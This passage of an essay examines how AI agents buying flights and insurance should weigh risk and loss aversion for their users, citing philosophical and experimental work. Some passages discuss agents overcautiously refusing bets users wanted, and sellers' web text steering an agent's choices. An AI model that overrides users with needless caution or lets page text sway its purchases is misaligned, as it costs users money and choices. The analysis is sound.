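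None of this helps someone who will take the gamble only once, because they have a 50% chance of losing $100 and no later gambles to make up for it. It also doesn't help if 100 different people take one gamble each. The company running their agents would see a total gain of about $2,500, but around 50 of its users would have lost $100 that they may not have wanted to risk. The winners' gains would help the losers only if the users had agreed to share the results equally, in which case each would expect to gain $25 and have only a 1.8% chance of losing anything.

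Even a person who intends to take the whole series of gambles needs enough money to cover a run of losses. Someone with only $300 to spare has a one-in-eight chance of losing it all in the first three gambles.

The 1.8% figure also assumes that the gambles are independent, as Thoma assumes for her cases. Suppose instead that they share conditions, which are good half the time and bad half the time. Every gamble has a 60% chance of winning in good conditions and a 40% chance in bad ones. A single gamble is no different from before, but a series becomes much riskier:

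| Number of gambles | Average total gain | Chance of an overall loss, independent gambles | Chance of an overall loss, shared conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | $250 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | $2,500 | 1.8% | 23% |
| 10,000 | $250,000 | virtually zero | 25% |

In bad conditions the gambles only break even on average, so taking more of them does not remove the risk. Agents' purchases could be correlated in this way. An epidemic might make thousands of users cancel their flights in the same week, and copies of one system would all have made the same decision about insurance.

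### Who bears the risk

Thoma sees good arguments for both answers to the moral proxy problem. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for decisions that make sense only in the aggregate. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, so companies and governments may have a duty not to impose one attitude on everyone. Such a duty would favour risk settings that each user can adjust.

Designers, however, decide thousands of cases at once. If they copy their users' caution, they have to disregard the worse overall results they can foresee. But if they impose risk neutrality, they take central control of decisions that people used to make for themselves. Thoma doesn't say which perspective designers should adopt, but she argues that they can't adopt both for the same decision, because the two can require different actions.

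The case for the designer's perspective is stronger when the risk falls on other people. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Its passenger is safe either way. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. Many drivers might stay in lane to rule out killing two people, but their caution is a poor reason to expose the public to more deaths. A shopping agent mostly risks its user's own money, so the case for following the user's risk attitude is much stronger.

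### When the agent does not know the user's attitude

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma distinguishes three views about choosing for someone else. The first allows us to apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including our own. The second requires us to apply one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whoever the person is. The third requires us to defer to the person's own attitude.

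Philosophers disagree about whether to act on a person's risk attitude even when we know it. Buchak thinks we have to defer to it, while Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to choose more cautiously for people than they would for themselves.

Evidence is mixed on whether people choose more cautiously for others than for themselves. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes an analysis of 18 studies with 4,784 participants. It found that people were more cautious for others by about a third of a standard deviation when losses were possible, but found no significant difference when there were only gains. Thoma cites another analysis that found no consistent shift towards caution.

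Buchak also argues that when we don't know a person's risk attitude, we should assume the most cautious one that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues repeat her example of a driver who discovers that the rear seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but doesn't need it to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all of them would rather have taken the risk. If a reasonable person can have λ = 2, an agent following this rule should refuse the $150/$100 gamble for a new user.

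Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can harm people too. A client whose financial planner is too timid loses the chance of a higher income, and future income is worth having for the same reasons as present savings. Anyone who assumes that a loss matters more than a missed gain has already assumed a good deal of risk aversion.

Buchak can reply that we owe people a stronger justification for a bad result than for a missed opportunity. That is convincing for seat belts, where the bad result is a serious injury, but less so for a $100 bet. Chapman and colleagues found that about half of Americans give losses less weight than gains, so an AI system that followed the risk attitude of the most cautious reasonable person would turn down many bets its users wanted. Each refusal would cost the user $25 on average.

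In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht (2021) argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a bigger risk for someone else than maximising expected utility would recommend. She thinks this is easiest to justify when all the options are bad. A patient with only poor treatments left might be an example.

When designers choose one rule for many people, respecting everyone's attitude to risk can also conflict with choosing what is sure to turn out better overall. Suppose two users each value a 50% chance of $100 at $40. An agent can give each of them $45, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets $100. Both prefer the $45, so an agent that defers to them hands out $90 in total, when the coin toss would have handed out $100 for certain. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites several proofs that this kind of conflict can arise.

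*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) raises a related problem for Buchak's argument, which relies on similar caution, that society should give extra weight to the worse off. Her approach can recommend some choices that go against every rational person's preferences and others that guarantee a worse distribution. Buchak (2026) further develops the connection between taking risks for one person and distributing benefits among many, in a framework that covers both known and unknown attitudes.

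### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote their three papers for Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI. They compare two models of what an AI agent is for. A proxy agent represents its user and copies their attitude to risk, like an assistant who answers email in an employer's name. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and its developer sets or limits how much risk it takes. Users might choose among such tools, as they choose among pension funds labelled conservative, moderate and aggressive.

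Whether an AI system should act as a proxy or a tool depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's retirement savings without permission and wins. If the client was cautious only to end up with more money, they have lost nothing they value. If they also care about not having their savings put at risk, the adviser has deprived them of something despite the profit. A proxy would respect that concern, but a tool might not.

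Clatterbuck and colleagues see considerable advantages in tools. Developers may share the blame for what their agents do, so they have reason to rule out reckless settings, such as letting a car drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. They can also test a small set of agents and publish the results, which is harder when every agent copies a different person's risk attitude. For an AI travel agent, the results could include how many flights its users missed and how long they spent in airports.

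Proxies also need an accurate measure of each user's risk attitude, which is hard to get. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend against asking about hypothetical lotteries, though economists often do. People are more cautious when the payoffs are real, particularly when they are large. Which of two people appears more cautious can even depend on the method used.

Simply asking people how willing they are to take risks in general seems to work better. In a German survey of about 22,000 people, answers to this question predicted risk-taking in experiments with real money. One underlying trait explained about 60% of the differences in people's attitudes across areas such as driving, health and finance.

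Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent first ask users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then place them in one of five broad classes. For an international flight, it might get a user to the airport six hours early if they answer 0 or 1, three hours early if they answer 4 to 6, and one hour early if they answer 9 or 10. It would then adjust to the user's behaviour in each area separately, so that what it learned about flights would not affect decisions about health.

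This is a sensible starting point, but the paper does not test it as a whole. The question measures general willingness to take risks, not the loss-aversion coefficient λ, so a keen rock climber may answer 9 and still hate losing $100.

They also propose that, after a bad result, an agent could tell the user that the result had a 20% chance of happening and ask whether to keep making such decisions. To avoid nudging users towards caution, the agent should ask just as often when the same kind of risk has paid off.

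### Loss aversion in language models

An AI agent's choices may reflect the risk attitude of its underlying language model. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B on coin tosses with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of between $2 and $10, with 100 runs in each condition. With no other information, GPT-4o was only slightly loss averse, with an average λ of 1.09. Its λ rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of Brown and colleagues' analysis, which reports an average of nearly 2 for people, and was 1.04 after it read an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion.

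If those figures carried over to the $150/$100 gamble, GPT-4o would accept it at λ = 1.09, where it is worth about +$20, and refuse it at λ = 1.79, where it is worth about −$15, so one paragraph of text would have reversed the decision. Qwen's λ changed much less, from 1.05 after the abstract that reported little loss aversion to 1.17 after Brown and colleagues' abstract.

Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models copy human biases even from texts that call them biases. But they told the models to answer using only the information provided, which a model could have taken as an instruction to choose as the people in the study did.

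Another of their experiments avoids that problem. They described a made-up study to the models and then asked the models to make their own choices. λ was about 1.2 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for Qwen when the people in the study were loss averse, and about 1.1 and 0.9 when they favoured gains. The results were almost the same whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583, although a small sample is much weaker evidence about people in general.

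These experiments test how models respond to text in a prompt, so they don't show that loss aversion entered the models from human writing during training. Yechiam and Tarabeih nevertheless think models learn from reported behaviour in a similar way. Both models date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

The models also drew the wrong conclusion from people's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih told them that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people had preferred, for example, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This shows only that people would rather have more money. GPT-4o interpreted it as a liking for Tenits in every run, and both models then tended to favour Tenits themselves. If a user once chose a brand's larger packet over another brand's smaller one at the same price, a shopping agent with the same fault could conclude that the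 user likes the brand.

A designer could use this sensitivity to steer an agent by describing the user's attitude to risk in its instructions. Sellers could use it too, since a web page stating that most travellers buy cancellation cover might make an agent more likely to buy it. When GPT-4o judged all the bets together instead of one at a time in a follow-up test, the behaviour of the people in the study affected its choice only when the possible gain and loss were equal. Judging options together is a promising safeguard, but designers would need to test it on current models and real shopping pages.

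### Copying, correcting, asking or setting a default

A designer can have an agent copy the user's past choices, so that it keeps buying cancellation cover for someone who has always bought it. This is a natural policy when only the user's own money is at stake, but it fails if their past choices don't show what they wanted. They may have bought the cover because the airline had already ticked the box. Copying can also fail when the agent makes a choice far more often than the user did. Someone who flew twice a year may never have considered what they would want over 50 flights.

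An agent that corrects the user will leave out the cover and save $12 a flight on average. That helps someone who misjudged the odds or never calculated the average cost. But the agent may have the odds wrong. Going without cover is cheaper on average only if the chance of cancelling is below 25%, and a user with a seriously ill parent may know that theirs is 30%. If the user knows the odds and wants the cover anyway, the agent has exposed them to a loss they had reason to think was insured.

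Asking avoids some of these errors, but it takes the user's time. If the extra weight on the lost fare is a genuine value, going without cover is a mistake that costs the user $96 − $60 = $36. If it is a bias, buying cover is a mistake that costs $12. An answer is worth most when the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the weight is a genuine value, because buying and not buying then have the same expected cost of error, 0.25 × $36 = 0.75 × $12 = $9. Even a perfectly reliable answer is therefore worth at most $9 for one flight.

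That may not justify an interruption, but an answer that applied to 20 flights, each judged separately, could be worth up to $180. The agent would do better to ask once about cancellation cover than about every ticket. Asking still fails if the offer expires before the user replies, or if the user is tired or defers to the agent.

A default risk attitude lets the agent act without waiting for an answer, and the user can change it later. But many people will keep the default out of inertia, as they do with pension contributions, so the designer will in effect have decided for them. The choice of default therefore needs as much justification as a correction.

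The better default depends on the purchase. Risk neutrality makes sense for small, frequent and largely independent risks when the same user gets the gains and bears the losses. A cautious default is better when a single loss could leave the user unable to pay the rent. Using one default for every purchase would mean spending too much on insurance against small risks or taking too much risk when the rent is at stake.

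Users are more likely to correct a bad default if they can see what it does. After ten flights, the agent could report that cover had cost $600 and saved the user $480 on two cancelled trips. The user could then decide whether the protection was worth the extra $120, and turn it off if it wasn't.
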